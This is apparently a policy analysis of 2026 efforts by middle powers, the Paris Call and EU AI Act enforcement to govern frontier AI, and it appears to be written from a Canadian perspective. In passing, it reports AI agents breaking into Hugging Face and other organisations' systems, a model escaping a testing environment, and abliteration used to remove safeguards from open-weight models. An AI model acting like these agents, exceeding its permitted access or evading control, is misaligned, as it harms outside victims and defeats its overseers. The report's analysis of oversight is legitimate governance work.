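OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and its chief executive, Clément Delangue, suggested that companies should have to share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did. Investigators would find these more useful than a company's summary. Delangue also wanted wider use of open-source AI to spread capabilities beyond a few companies and countries. That could help countries like Canada escape dependence on American suppliers, but it would make AI harder to control, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people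 have already downloaded.

### How the superpowers answered

Aguirre reports that President Trump had already rejected any international scheme to govern AI when he addressed the General Assembly on 22 September. At the Security Council the next day, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The United States has a veto in the Council, so its opposition rules out a binding decision there for now. Other countries could still create an institution among themselves, but it would have no authority over developers in California.

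A week later, on 29 September, Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. Görgen writes that it recommends internal controls, leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose penalties. This is almost the opposite of independent evaluation, and it suggests that Trump objects less to safety promises than to letting outsiders enforce them.

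China does not oppose international oversight of AI within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). However, it did not sign the Call for Control, even though the institution that Støre and Stubb proposed would belong to the UN's member states. Beijing's openness may be sincere, but as long as Washington refuses oversight, China can support it without having to let foreigners inspect its own developers.

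### The US–China arrangement on AI incidents

Despite their opposite positions, the United States and China agreed to what the Center on International Cooperation calls "a narrow US–China deal on AI incidents". The Center treats the deal as one of three levels on which governments are developing rules for AI, alongside coalitions of like-minded states and the UN's own processes. It thinks the separate efforts might eventually come together in the UN processes.

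The argument in Ottawa began with the claim that neither superpower has any interest in adding guardrails. The arrangement is weak evidence against that claim, because it covers only incidents in which an AI system has done something dangerous or appears to have. It does not limit what American or Chinese companies may build. Rivals can agree on such rules while they continue to race. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union adopted rules to prevent clashes between their warships at sea without restricting the size of either navy.

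A more defensible version of the Ottawa claim is that the superpowers will accept guardrails that reduce the risk of a crisis between them, but not ones that would slow their own developers. This still leaves a great deal for other countries to do. They might start with incident reporting, because it was the one measure that the 22 leaders, Bengio and all three chief executives supported in the same week. Washington is more likely to accept a limited request about incidents than a new institution.

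A deal between the United States and China does not protect third countries, however. On the day of the Council meeting, Australian prime minister Anthony Albanese disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government health statistics database. Australia is an American ally and had just signed the Call for Control, but it is not a party to such a deal. If middle powers want to hear about such incidents promptly, they need their own agreement with the United States or laws that require companies to report to them directly.

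### The Future of Life Institute's reaction

Some advocates of strict regulation thought the leaders had asked for too little. Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that has worked on extreme technological risks since 2014. He welcomed the week's calls for coordination but said the urgency of the situation "requires practical solutions". He wanted every country to do four things at once:

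- license AI systems, both before development and before release, and make companies guarantee that they are safe and controllable
- make companies liable for harm, with criminal liability for executives when the harm is significant
- halt work on the most dangerous capabilities, especially recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors
- exclude companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements from the national market

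Four days later the institute's policy director, Mark Brakel, responded to the Call for Control itself, urging pressure on companies to immediately limit their use of recursive self-improvement.

Aguirre's list is useful to a middle power because it sets out what each government should do at home. Without waiting for the UN, Canada could bar companies from selling unlicensed models to Canadians. It could not enforce a requirement for a licence before development on its own, because the development happens in another country. A halt to recursive self-improvement would also need the cooperation of the governments that host the developers.

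A government that bans a leading model also gives up some of the unhindered access to AI that Carney wants. A small country acting alone might lose the model without changing how its developer behaves. If all 20 countries and the rest of the EU acted together, the developer would lose a large market. The Call for Control would have been a natural place to threaten a joint ban, and Aguirre is right that nobody did.

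### What followed by December

The initiative led to further talks and statements. Urke (2026) reported on 12 October, in *Norge vil bidra til KI-kontroll*, that the Norwegian government was working on a new AI safety strategy, while researchers warned of AI-driven cyberattacks and biological threats. The strategy could turn the demand for mandatory testing into Norwegian law, though governments often use strategies to put off such decisions.

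The largest later step was the Paris Call of 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) presents it as a shared commitment to safe and secure AI. Finland also backed the call, and Stubb joined the meeting by video, according to Teige's *Finland's AI Safety Push* (2026).

Norway also sought to work with the United Kingdom, which had not signed the Call for Control. On 12 November, Micaelsen and Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, met in Oslo and signed the *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (Cabinet Office, 2026). It commits the two governments only to explore cooperation in several areas. In one, the UK AI Security Institute and its counterpart, AI Norway, would share methods for testing and evaluating models, along with what they know about the capabilities and risks of advanced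 AI. In another, the governments would look for ways their separate international initiatives could reinforce each other. If the institutes do start sharing, Norway will have a link to the testing expertise that the call's signatories lacked. The statement creates no legal obligations and does not mention the Call for Control.

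## The Paris Call of November 2026: governments and companies sign together

No AI company signed the Call for Control. Seven weeks later, on 9 November 2026, Emmanuel Macron got governments and developers to sign the same declaration, the Paris call for AI safety and security (the Paris Call). About 50 people took part in the talks, in Paris and online, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*. They included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft.

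The declaration is the closest thing so far to the platform of democracies that Macron announced at Evian, although Bahrain, a monarchy, also signed it. It includes the first promises that OpenAI and Anthropic have made in a joint text with Canada. Most of these promises are vague, and none has a deadline.

### Who signed

The Prime Minister of Canada published the first list of signatories that day:

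- **Governments:** Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway
- **Companies:** OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Sakana AI, Black Forest Labs, Synthesia and Domyn
- **Civil society:** LawZero (Bengio's AI safety organisation), SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and Ifri, a French institute for international relations

A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The Dutch government gives 9 November as the signing date for all nine countries, so the first list may have been incomplete. 10 Downing Street's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026) records that Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, joined Macron's call that day. The Dutch list leaves out the civil society bodies and Sakana AI, a Japanese developer. The civil society bodies may be missing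 because the list covers only governments and chief executives, but that doesn't explain Sakana's absence.

Only five of the 20 countries behind the Call for Control signed in Paris: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway. Germany, Australia, Singapore and the European Commission did not. But Macron brought in Britain and Japan, which, like France, had stayed out in September (Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* put the French absence in its headline). The Paris group is smaller, but it includes four members of the G7 and the best safety institute outside the superpowers.

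The most important non-signatories are the United States, China, Google and Meta. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, took part in the discussions, but his government did not sign. Amazon, xAI and every Chinese developer are also missing from both lists. Google's absence is especially damaging because Google, like OpenAI and Anthropic, builds some of the world's most capable models. Many of the companies that signed are far from the frontier, such as Synthesia, which makes video presenters, and Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators.

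### A common framework and a public repository

In the first of three commitments, policymakers, researchers and developers promise to create a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They want shared technical standards and tools that keep pace with the models. The framework would focus on misuse, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on the risks of growing autonomy, including loss of control. They expect the Network to help make methods and results comparable between countries, but give it no money or new powers.

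The signatories also agreed to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared repository that anyone can consult. This is one of the easiest promises to check, but they did not define what would fulfil it. At a minimum, they would have to deliver four things:

1. **A format that records how each test was done.** A list of bare scores would be as hard to compare as the first results of the Network's 2024 pilot. Each entry would need the exact version of the model, the instructions, the tools it could use and the number of attempts.
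2. **A written rule on what is sensitive.** The repository would also have to show when somebody had withheld a result. Otherwise, a missing entry could mean that the model had passed, that it had failed or that nobody had tested it.
3. **A host.** Someone has to run the repository, pay for it and correct mistakes.
4. **Regular entries.** Signatories would have to add results for each frontier model they build or test, within a fixed time. Results that appear before release could affect a government's decision, while results that appear a year later would mostly interest historians.

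The signatories could claim success with far less, because they wrote only that the published material "could encompass" things like test results, benchmarking tools and protocols for red-teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses). A website with a few old protocols might be enough. A government that tests no models would have nothing to publish, so it could never break the promise. Canada's safety institute has no record of running a model in the Network's joint tests, so even one complete evaluation of a frontier model would be progress.

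The exception for sensitive findings is reasonable, because a detailed account of how a model helped with a biological weapon could help someone make one. But the exception also covers the results that matter most. The signatories could publish the conclusions of such tests and send the details only to governments, though they did not say they would.

### "Strict compliance", but with which standards?

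The second commitment, on responsibility, contains the declaration's toughest sentence. The signatories promise "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that competent national authorities have set or recognised. Those authorities would oversee compliance throughout a model's life, with help from independent evaluators.

The effect of this promise depends on which authority is competent. OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies. If they answer only to their own government, they have promised to comply strictly with an administration that has ruled out mandatory licensing and did not sign the declaration. If they answer to the authorities of every country where they offer their models, the promise could be very useful to a middle power. Canada could write standards for frontier models and point out that OpenAI had already agreed to follow them. The signatories did not settle this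 question, and Canada has no such standards or authority yet.

Governments promised less about liability. They "recognize the need" for laws that clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders. They say such laws would protect the people affected and give companies legal certainty. They do not say who should pay, and they set no deadline for passing a law.

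Frontier developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also promised to support testing by qualified independent evaluators, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements". A company that already gives a few chosen testers access could reasonably conclude that it need not change anything.

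The promise on shutdown is firmer. Developers commit to building fail-safe mechanisms that can stop a model, including during training and internal use. This fills a gap in the Call for Control, which left out the damage models can do while companies are still testing them. A reliable shutdown mechanism might have shortened the attack on Hugging Face.

The companies promised only to have a shutdown switch. They did not say what would oblige them to use it, who could order them to, or how anyone outside would know that it worked. *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (Nichols, 2026) described the firms as committed to shutting their systems down "when things go awry", which is more than they agreed to. The promise also covers only operations "within their control", so it would not apply to copies of a model that other people had downloaded, or to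 a model that had escaped to somebody else's servers.

The developers only "acknowledge" another problem, which is that anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. One method, abliteration, finds and suppresses the part of the model's internal activity that produces refusals. The companies want to address this risk while preserving the benefits of open-weight models. Mistral and Hugging Face depend on such models, so it is not surprising that nobody proposed restricting them.

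Developers also accept that their internal rules must require continuous risk management, monitoring for new capabilities, and reporting lines that protect their researchers. They commit only to "working on" a clear governance structure with independent oversight.

### Warnings and whistleblowers

The third commitment is to share information, report incidents and set up early warning systems. The signatories call rapid alerts "essential", but they mostly recognise the value of measures without promising to take them. They see value in classifying incidents the same way, and in sharing timely information about serious cyber incidents, failures of control and earlier signs of serious harm. Companies and governments could share this information among themselves or with each other. The signatories also see value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

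The wording on incident reporting is disappointing because reporting had more support than any other measure in September. The signatories could have agreed in Paris to tell each other about a serious incident within, say, three days. The Paris Call would not oblige OpenAI to warn Canada promptly if one of its agents got into a government database, as one did in Australia.

Governments did make one clear promise, to offer secure and confidential channels through which whistleblowers, including company employees, can raise concerns about systemic risks without fear of legal or professional retaliation. A country can set up such a channel without Washington's help, and it could bring in the kind of information that the policy advocate in Ottawa had only second-hand. Protecting whistleblowers from retaliation is harder. A researcher in San Francisco could write to an office in Ottawa, but Canadian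 law could not stop an American employer from dismissing her. The channel would work best for staff in the signatory countries, including those at Cohere in Canada and Mistral in France.

### The precedent of Seoul

Governments had already sought safety promises from companies. In May 2024, at the AI summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen companies signed at first, and four more joined later. The group was broader than the one in Paris and included Google, Meta, Amazon, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, as well as five companies that later signed the Paris Call: Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

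The Seoul companies agreed to set the threshold at which a severe risk from a model would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risk below it. Each company also agreed to publish a safety framework explaining this before the Paris summit of February 2025.

The signatories did fairly well at publishing their frameworks. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies with new or updated frameworks in 2025, which suggests that more than half of the signatories published one, though some were late and others never did. The substance was weaker because each company set its own thresholds.

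Nobody had the job of deciding whether a company had broken the Seoul commitments. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of violating them because it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro that March and published a detailed account of its safety tests only weeks later. Google answered that it was fulfilling its commitments, and the dispute ended there.

The promise to stop has fared worst. *Le Bon, la Brute et le Truand*, by the French AI safety organisation CeSIA, reports that Anthropic dropped its best-known pledge while most observers were watching its dispute with the US Department of Defense. The company had promised never to train or deploy a model before showing that its safeguards were sufficient. The pledge was Anthropic's own policy, but it closely resembles the strictest of the Seoul commitments. If a company known for caution would not keep such a promise, its competitors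 probably won't either.

### Did the companies soften the terms?

There are good reasons to have companies sign. Companies train and use models internally, beyond the reach of any government in the coalition, so a promise about shutting down a model in training is worth little without their signatures. They are also the first to know about incidents, and a public signature gives employees, journalists and courts a commitment to quote later.

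Having companies sign alongside governments seems to have led to softer wording. In September, Canada, Norway, Finland, the Netherlands and Bahrain asked for mandatory testing and independent evaluation. In November, the same five governments signed a text in which developers support independent evaluation where appropriate. The November text also has no capability thresholds, and it has a possible "cooperation mechanism" in place of the international institution in the September text.

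The evidence that companies weakened the Paris Call is circumstantial. No drafting history is public, and France, the host, had not backed the tougher September text either. Company participation also did not prevent a stricter commitment in Seoul in 2024, where the companies that signed accepted a duty to stop at a dangerous threshold. A more likely explanation for the difference is that they had less to lose in 2024, when their models were far from that threshold. By late 2026, models had broken into real systems during tests, and the same promise might have forced a company to halt work on its next product.

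The Paris Call still compares well with the White House pledge of September, which Euronews' *Les géants de l'IA signent à la Maison-Blanche un accord "moral" d'autocontrôle* (2026) described as a "moral" agreement on self-control. In Paris, two of the leading developers at least accepted the principle of oversight by public authorities and evaluation by outsiders, and the governments did not have to offer anything in return. However, the governments did not threaten companies that ignore the declaration with any penalty, such as losing access to the British, Japanese or Canadian market.

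### No deadline, and a rival in the G20

The signatories promised a "structured framework for cooperation" but set no date for it, appointed no secretariat and did not schedule another meeting. The published texts also differ slightly. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version include verification among the areas where the signatories want immediate results, but the version on the Canadian prime minister's website omits it. The Canadian page went up about an hour before the French one, so it may be an earlier draft. The difference has no legal effect, but the declaration needs verification more than anything else, and Canada should correct its copy if it supports verification.

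CeSIA complained that the declaration can't be enforced, and Stanciuc pointed out that it contains no shared limits on risk. Before the Paris meeting, CeSIA had argued in *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* for an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sets nuclear safety standards and carries out inspections. The new body would set common red lines for AI and check that developers respected them. CeSIA thought that companies and governments would abandon, evade or ignore voluntary principles.

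AI Safety Connect, which signed the Paris Call, had also wanted more. In September it joined CeSIA and The Future Society in calling for limits on recursive self-improvement (AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026)), which the Paris Call does not include. It evidently thought a weak agreement was worth signing, so its signature doesn't show that it considers the terms sufficient.

Macron answered such criticism by saying that everyone's commitment would guarantee safety. After Seoul, that is hard to believe without some way of checking that the signatories keep their promises. A better defence is that governments can now turn the promises into law one by one, and that companies will find it awkward to oppose rules they have endorsed. Nichols was right to doubt how well the declaration would work without the United States and China.

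Britain is already preparing its own text, the Manchester Compact. On 30 November, Burnham put human control of AI at the centre of Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) reported that the proposed compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks. This overlaps heavily with what Britain signed in Paris three weeks earlier, but the G20 includes both the United States and China. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can lead on global guardrails through the G20 but needs both countries on board. Burnham would therefore have to persuade Washington to accept much of what it declined to sign in Paris.

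## Rules at home: what middle powers have made binding

In Paris, OpenAI and Anthropic promised to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. Most potential coalition members have no such standards for frontier models. The main exception is the European Union. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to fine the developer of a dangerous model or order the model off the market. A coalition would have one working law to build on, and many guidelines, strategies and unfinished bills.

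### Counting the rules in twenty jurisdictions

Schwab and colleagues counted these rules one by one. Their August 2026 paper covers the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions, ranging from Britain, Canada and Japan to Kenya and Peru. Five researchers searched official sources for laws, bills, guidelines and strategies adopted or published by 30 July. A document counted if it defined general-purpose AI or a type of it, such as generative AI, or if it contained rules on dangers specific to such models. They found 101 documents that qualified and asked four questions about each jurisdiction:

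1. **Risk assessment:** does anyone have to look for large-scale dangers from a model?
2. **Evaluation:** does anyone have to test the model, or check what its developer claims about it?
3. **Prohibitions:** what does the jurisdiction forbid, and who would notice a breach?
4. **Incident reporting:** does anyone have to tell an authority about serious harm?

The researchers made a record for each section of a document that answered one of these questions. They noted the document's legal status separately from the strength of its wording, because a guideline can use the word "must" without having legal force. They also noted who had to act, and when. If a complete search found nothing, they recorded an absence. In total, they recorded 382 provisions and 205 absences. Anthropic's Claude Opus models proposed most of the entries, and a researcher checked each one against the original text.

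Sixteen jurisdictions have provisions in at least three of the four areas, though Germany is included only because of EU law. But just 85 of the 382 provisions, or 22 per cent, are in binding law. The EU and Brazil account for 44 of those, and about half the jurisdictions have no binding provisions of their own.

Fewer than a quarter of the provisions on risk assessment require anyone to share the results with a named authority, so a company could find a serious danger and lawfully keep it to itself. Six of the 136 provisions on evaluation are in binding law. Ninety let organisations assess themselves, and most provisions do not say what result would count as a failure.

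The researchers also found 127 prohibitions, of which 90 forbid a use of AI and only 24 forbid a capability. A regulator can test for a capability before release, but can enforce a ban on a use only after somebody has broken it. Incident reporting is the weakest area, with 27 provisions, only three of which set both a deadline and a penalty. Two of those three are in EU law, and the other applies to Brazil's courts.

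The most important conclusion for a coalition is that, outside the EU, only South Korea imposes a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models. Schwab and colleagues write in their summary that no jurisdiction outside the EU does so, but their chapter on evaluation lists Article 30 of South Korea's AI Framework Act as a binding duty that reaches developers. The Korean rules cover fewer models than the EU's because a model must exceed 10<sup>26</sup> training operations and also meet separate tests of how advanced and how risky it is, whereas the EU's threshold is 10<sup>25</sup>. A model trained with 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations would normally face the EU's strictest duties but fall outside the Korean class.

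Schwab and colleagues recorded what documents require, but did not observe what companies do. This matters in Japan, which has no binding law on general-purpose AI but where, an expert told them, companies understand guidance from a ministry to mean "obey". Such informal pressure works best on firms that need a regulator's goodwill, though, and a developer in California has little reason to treat Canadian advice as an order. The researchers also built their four areas partly from the EU's own law, so the EU was bound to score well. They left out defence and national security, where governments may keep their strictest rules. They chose the jurisdictions for variety, so the percentages do not describe middle powers in general.

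### Canada and the United Kingdom

Canada has provisions on risk assessment, evaluation and prohibitions, but none on reporting serious incidents. Its only definition, which appears in guidance, covers generative AI and describes what such systems produce, but not how capable or general they are. Schwab and colleagues group Canada with Britain and Japan, where the government builds the capacity to test models and companies take part by agreement.

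A Canadian expert told the researchers that the country's voluntary code carries little weight because the major frontier developers have not signed it. After the failure of the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, the expert did not expect another attempt at an economy-wide law, because the government's priority is commercialising AI. The expert also said the national research council had recently advertised for a frontier-model evaluation function. Canada is therefore getting better at finding dangers without gaining power to act on them. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's new name, the Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science institute, reflects this focus on evaluation.

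Counting documents can be misleading. Britain has 16, with 44 provisions, but only 12 provisions are binding. All 12 are in the Online Safety Act 2023 and the Crime and Policing Act 2026, and none places a duty on developers of general-purpose models. The UK AI Security Institute has no statutory mandate and tests the models that companies choose to submit. Two of the governments most eager to lead other middle powers therefore have no law requiring frontier developers to do any testing.

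### A binding treaty that misses frontier models

In February 2025, Canada signed the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, the only binding international treaty on AI. The Council, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, had opened the convention for signature in September 2024.

Schwab and colleagues left the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence out of their count because it creates no duties aimed at general-purpose models. Its article on risk covers AI systems in general, and the text does not mention loss of control or AI help with biological and chemical weapons. It also exempts national security. Eleven countries from outside the Council of Europe helped negotiate it, but none came from Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia. A coalition could borrow the convention's legal form but would have to write nearly all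 the provisions on frontier models itself.

### What the EU requires of developers

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has two levels of duties for general-purpose models. Every provider must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning that they could cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of California's threshold, although a developer can argue that its model is an exception. The developer of such a model must:

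- notify the Commission once it knows that it is developing one
- evaluate the model, including by attacking it on purpose to find weaknesses
- assess and reduce the systemic risks
- keep the model secure
- report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay

The developer does not need a licence before release, and it can do the testing itself.

These duties are quite general, so a code of practice, published in 2025, explains how to meet them. Its safety chapter covers dangers such as cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. It sets a timetable for reporting incidents and commits developers not to proceed if they cannot keep the risk acceptable. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* reports that most of the relevant providers have signed. A developer can refuse to sign and meet its duties in some other way.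 Schwab and colleagues point out that the most detailed rules on frontier models in their sample therefore bind only developers who chose to accept them. A 2026 amendment to the Act also removed the Commission's power to extend a code to everyone.

Developers have had to comply since August 2025, though older models have until August 2027. The Commission could not punish developers until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, examine a model, require safeguards, and restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The law firm CMS notes that evaluations under the Commission's proposed procedures could involve access to source code and model weights. Schwab and colleagues' sample includes eleven jurisdictions with an evaluation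 body, but only the EU's body can act on what it finds.

Much of the Act has been delayed. Amendments postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, until 2 December 2027. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) adds that high-risk systems built into regulated products have until August 2028. But the delay did not affect the powers over general-purpose models, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. Staffing is a bigger worry for frontier safety. Lawfare cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for this work by 2030.

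### The first enforcement test

The Commission faced a difficult case before its powers began. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Commission officials were already talking to both companies on 31 July, according to Foo in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models, with extra questions for those whose models carry systemic risk. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that supervision had been very cooperative until then. The public tone changed too. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was high time for the companies to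 "get their house in order" and that in extreme cases the Commission could recall a model. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considered this threat new in connection with specific incidents.

OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. In November the Commission also asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

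It is unclear whether the Act applies to these incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) asked whether it covers models that escape from a testing environment. Lawyers told reporters that the Act's research exemption covers testing. If they are right, the Act applies to the models that companies sell but not to the experiments in which some of the year's worst incidents began. The Commission could reply that an agent inside another company's servers is no longer part of an experiment. It could also argue that a developer that cannot contain a model during testing has not properly assessed the risks of the similar models it sells. Nobody has yet tested either argument in court.

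By 6 December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. Formal proceedings could open that month, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A fine would take longer, because the EU's procedural rules, published on EUR-Lex, give a provider the right to respond to preliminary findings first.

Several civil society groups, including CeSIA and The Future Society, want the Commission to use all its powers if necessary. In an open letter that Uuk describes, they complained that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations. They also urged European leaders to support Canada's proposed Technology Stability Board. A partnership with the EU would be useful to Canada because the EU has enforcement powers that the board would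 lack.

### Would European rules protect anyone else?

Canada might not need its own law if companies followed the European one everywhere. Lawyers call it the Brussels effect when a company applies EU rules worldwide because that is cheaper than running a separate version of its product for Europe. The usual example is the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. To comply with it, companies rebuilt the systems that collect and store personal data, and then had little reason to maintain a weaker system for other countries.

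Schwab and colleagues cite an argument by J. Christoph that AI is different, because a company can sell an identical model in every market and change only the paperwork. It can give European customers a full risk assessment and Canadians the minimum. The company has already paid to build the model, which is the expensive part, so keeping two sets of documents costs little. Christoph makes a partial exception for frontier models, because reducing their risks may eventually require changes to the models themselves.

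They contrast this with an earlier argument by M. V. Iradukunda, who wrote in 2025 that the safety measures in the code of practice apply to the whole model. Customising a model for each market would be costly, so the code becomes the worldwide baseline for companies that sign it. For example, a developer that trains a model to refuse requests for help with a biological weapon is unlikely to train a separate version for Canada without that safeguard.

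The two arguments fit different duties. Incident reports and training summaries are paperwork, and Canada will not receive them just because Brussels does. Changes made in training will probably reach Canadians. Filters that block dangerous requests are a harder case, because a developer could switch them on only for users in Europe. The developer could also keep the model out of Europe entirely. The June order against Anthropic offers some support for Iradukunda, because the company restored Fable with one new filter instead of building a separate version for foreigners. But the order came from the company's own government, so it put far more pressure on Anthropic than European paperwork would.

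### Leicht's case for governing deployment

Anton Leicht thinks the problem is mainly political. He accepts that a large market can in principle force a developer to change how it builds its models, and he calls the safety chapter of the code of practice a very effective tool. But he doubts that the EU could enforce it against serious resistance. He argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that a frontier developer could turn to the American government for help as soon as a rule became too annoying.

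He argues that regulating foreign companies works best when few people are paying attention. Officials can negotiate technical rules quietly, and by the time politicians notice, companies have built their compliance systems around them. He thinks this helped the GDPR succeed. AI is now a major political issue, and Washington watches closely for foreign rules on its technology companies. "The heyday of governing the US from outside its borders is over", he writes, and he does not expect a Democratic administration to change that.

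He also thinks the attempt does harm, because it lets American opponents dismiss safety rules as a European import and asks middle powers to use scarce influence on a global benefit while their own interests suffer. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he said that countries without frontier models will by default take on all the risks of AI and get few of the benefits. He wants them to concentrate on deployment, meaning how people and organisations use AI within their borders. He thinks they should invest in defences against AI-assisted attacks and protect workers whose income might move to American companies. Leicht and Ball (2026) add in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers could lead in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

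*The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, draws a similar lesson from the June order. It argues that governments cannot stop AI itself, so they should try to control its most dangerous uses.

Schwab and colleagues' results support part of this case. Outside the EU and South Korea, middle powers have hardly tried to regulate frontier developers. Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile have drafted demanding bills, but none has passed. Most existing rules apply to the organisations that buy and use AI, so these countries have already largely made the change Leicht recommends.

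Some deployment rules are also binding in practice. Financial regulators in several countries have issued guidance to banks, and a bank in the United Arab Emirates that ignored the central bank's guidance would risk its licence. Governments can also impose requirements through purchasing. Japan requires companies that sell generative AI to the government to complete checks on their systems. Leicht regards purchasing conditions as neutral if they specify what evidence a supplier must provide, and warns only against those that favour domestic suppliers.

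But the study also shows that deployment rules have gaps. A duty to report fraud applies only when there is fraud, and a duty to report a data breach only when data leaks, so a model failure that causes neither may trigger no duty. Rules for banks and ministries also would not have covered the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because no customer had deployed them. Leicht would probably point out that better defences might have limited the damage, but then potential victims have to pay for protection against a developer's mistake.

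Leicht's prediction about European enforcement is still open. The delays he mentions mostly affected other parts of the Act, and the AI Office used its new powers within three weeks. He also doubts that the EU has gained much compared with California's Senate Bill 53. That undersells the Act, because SB 53 is a transparency law, while the Commission can take a model off the market. So far, though, the Commission has only asked questions and has not issued the kind of burdensome order that Leicht expects Washington to resist. He may well be right, but any proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic would be much better evidence than anything available when he wrote.

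### One dangerous model in Europe and Canada

Suppose an American company trains a model with 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and its own tests show that the model can help an amateur break into a hospital's computer network. The company adds a weak safeguard and releases the model worldwide.

In the EU, the company should have notified the Commission while it was still developing the model. It also had to test the model and reduce the risk. It would not need the Commission's approval to release the model, so Europeans could be using it before the Commission had read the test results. The AI Office could then demand those results, examine the model and require a stronger safeguard. If the company refused, the Commission could order it to withdraw the model. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million. If criminals used the model to attack a hospital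 in Lyon and seriously disrupted its work, the company would have to report the incident to the AI Office.

In Canada, the company would have none of these duties. It could choose whether to tell the Canadian AI Safety Institute about the test results. The institute could test the public version, but no Canadian authority could order a stronger safeguard based on the institute's findings. The bills on privacy and social media would not change this.

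If criminals used an AI model to attack a hospital in Halifax, the police could pursue them under ordinary criminal law. The hospital might have to report a leak of patient records, but the model's developer would not have to report anything. Evan Solomon could summon the developer's executives to Ottawa, as he did with OpenAI after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. They would probably come, but he could not fine them if they refused.

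The outcome in Brussels would still affect Canadians. If the Commission's demands led the company to retrain the model, Canadians would get the safer version too, but not if the company only added a filter for European users. If the company withdrew the model from Europe, Canadians would still have access to a model that European regulators considered too dangerous to sell.

Canada could close part of this gap with a short law requiring any developer with systemic-risk duties in the EU to give Ottawa the same notifications, test results and incident reports if it sells the model in Canada. The company would already have prepared most of these documents for Brussels, so the extra cost would be small. Companies can easily comply by changing only their paperwork, which weakens the Brussels effect but would be an advantage here. Such a modest rule would also give Washington less reason to retaliate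 than a ban would.

Schwab and colleagues make a compatible suggestion, that a country could keep its own database of serious incidents, use the European code's categories of harm, and share the entries with the AI Office. A reporting law would not let Canada stop a release unless Parliament also gave a regulator that power. But if Norway, Australia and Singapore passed the same law, coalition members would all receive the same warnings and would not have to spend years agreeing on what a frontier model or a serious incident is.

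## Pooling money, chips and research

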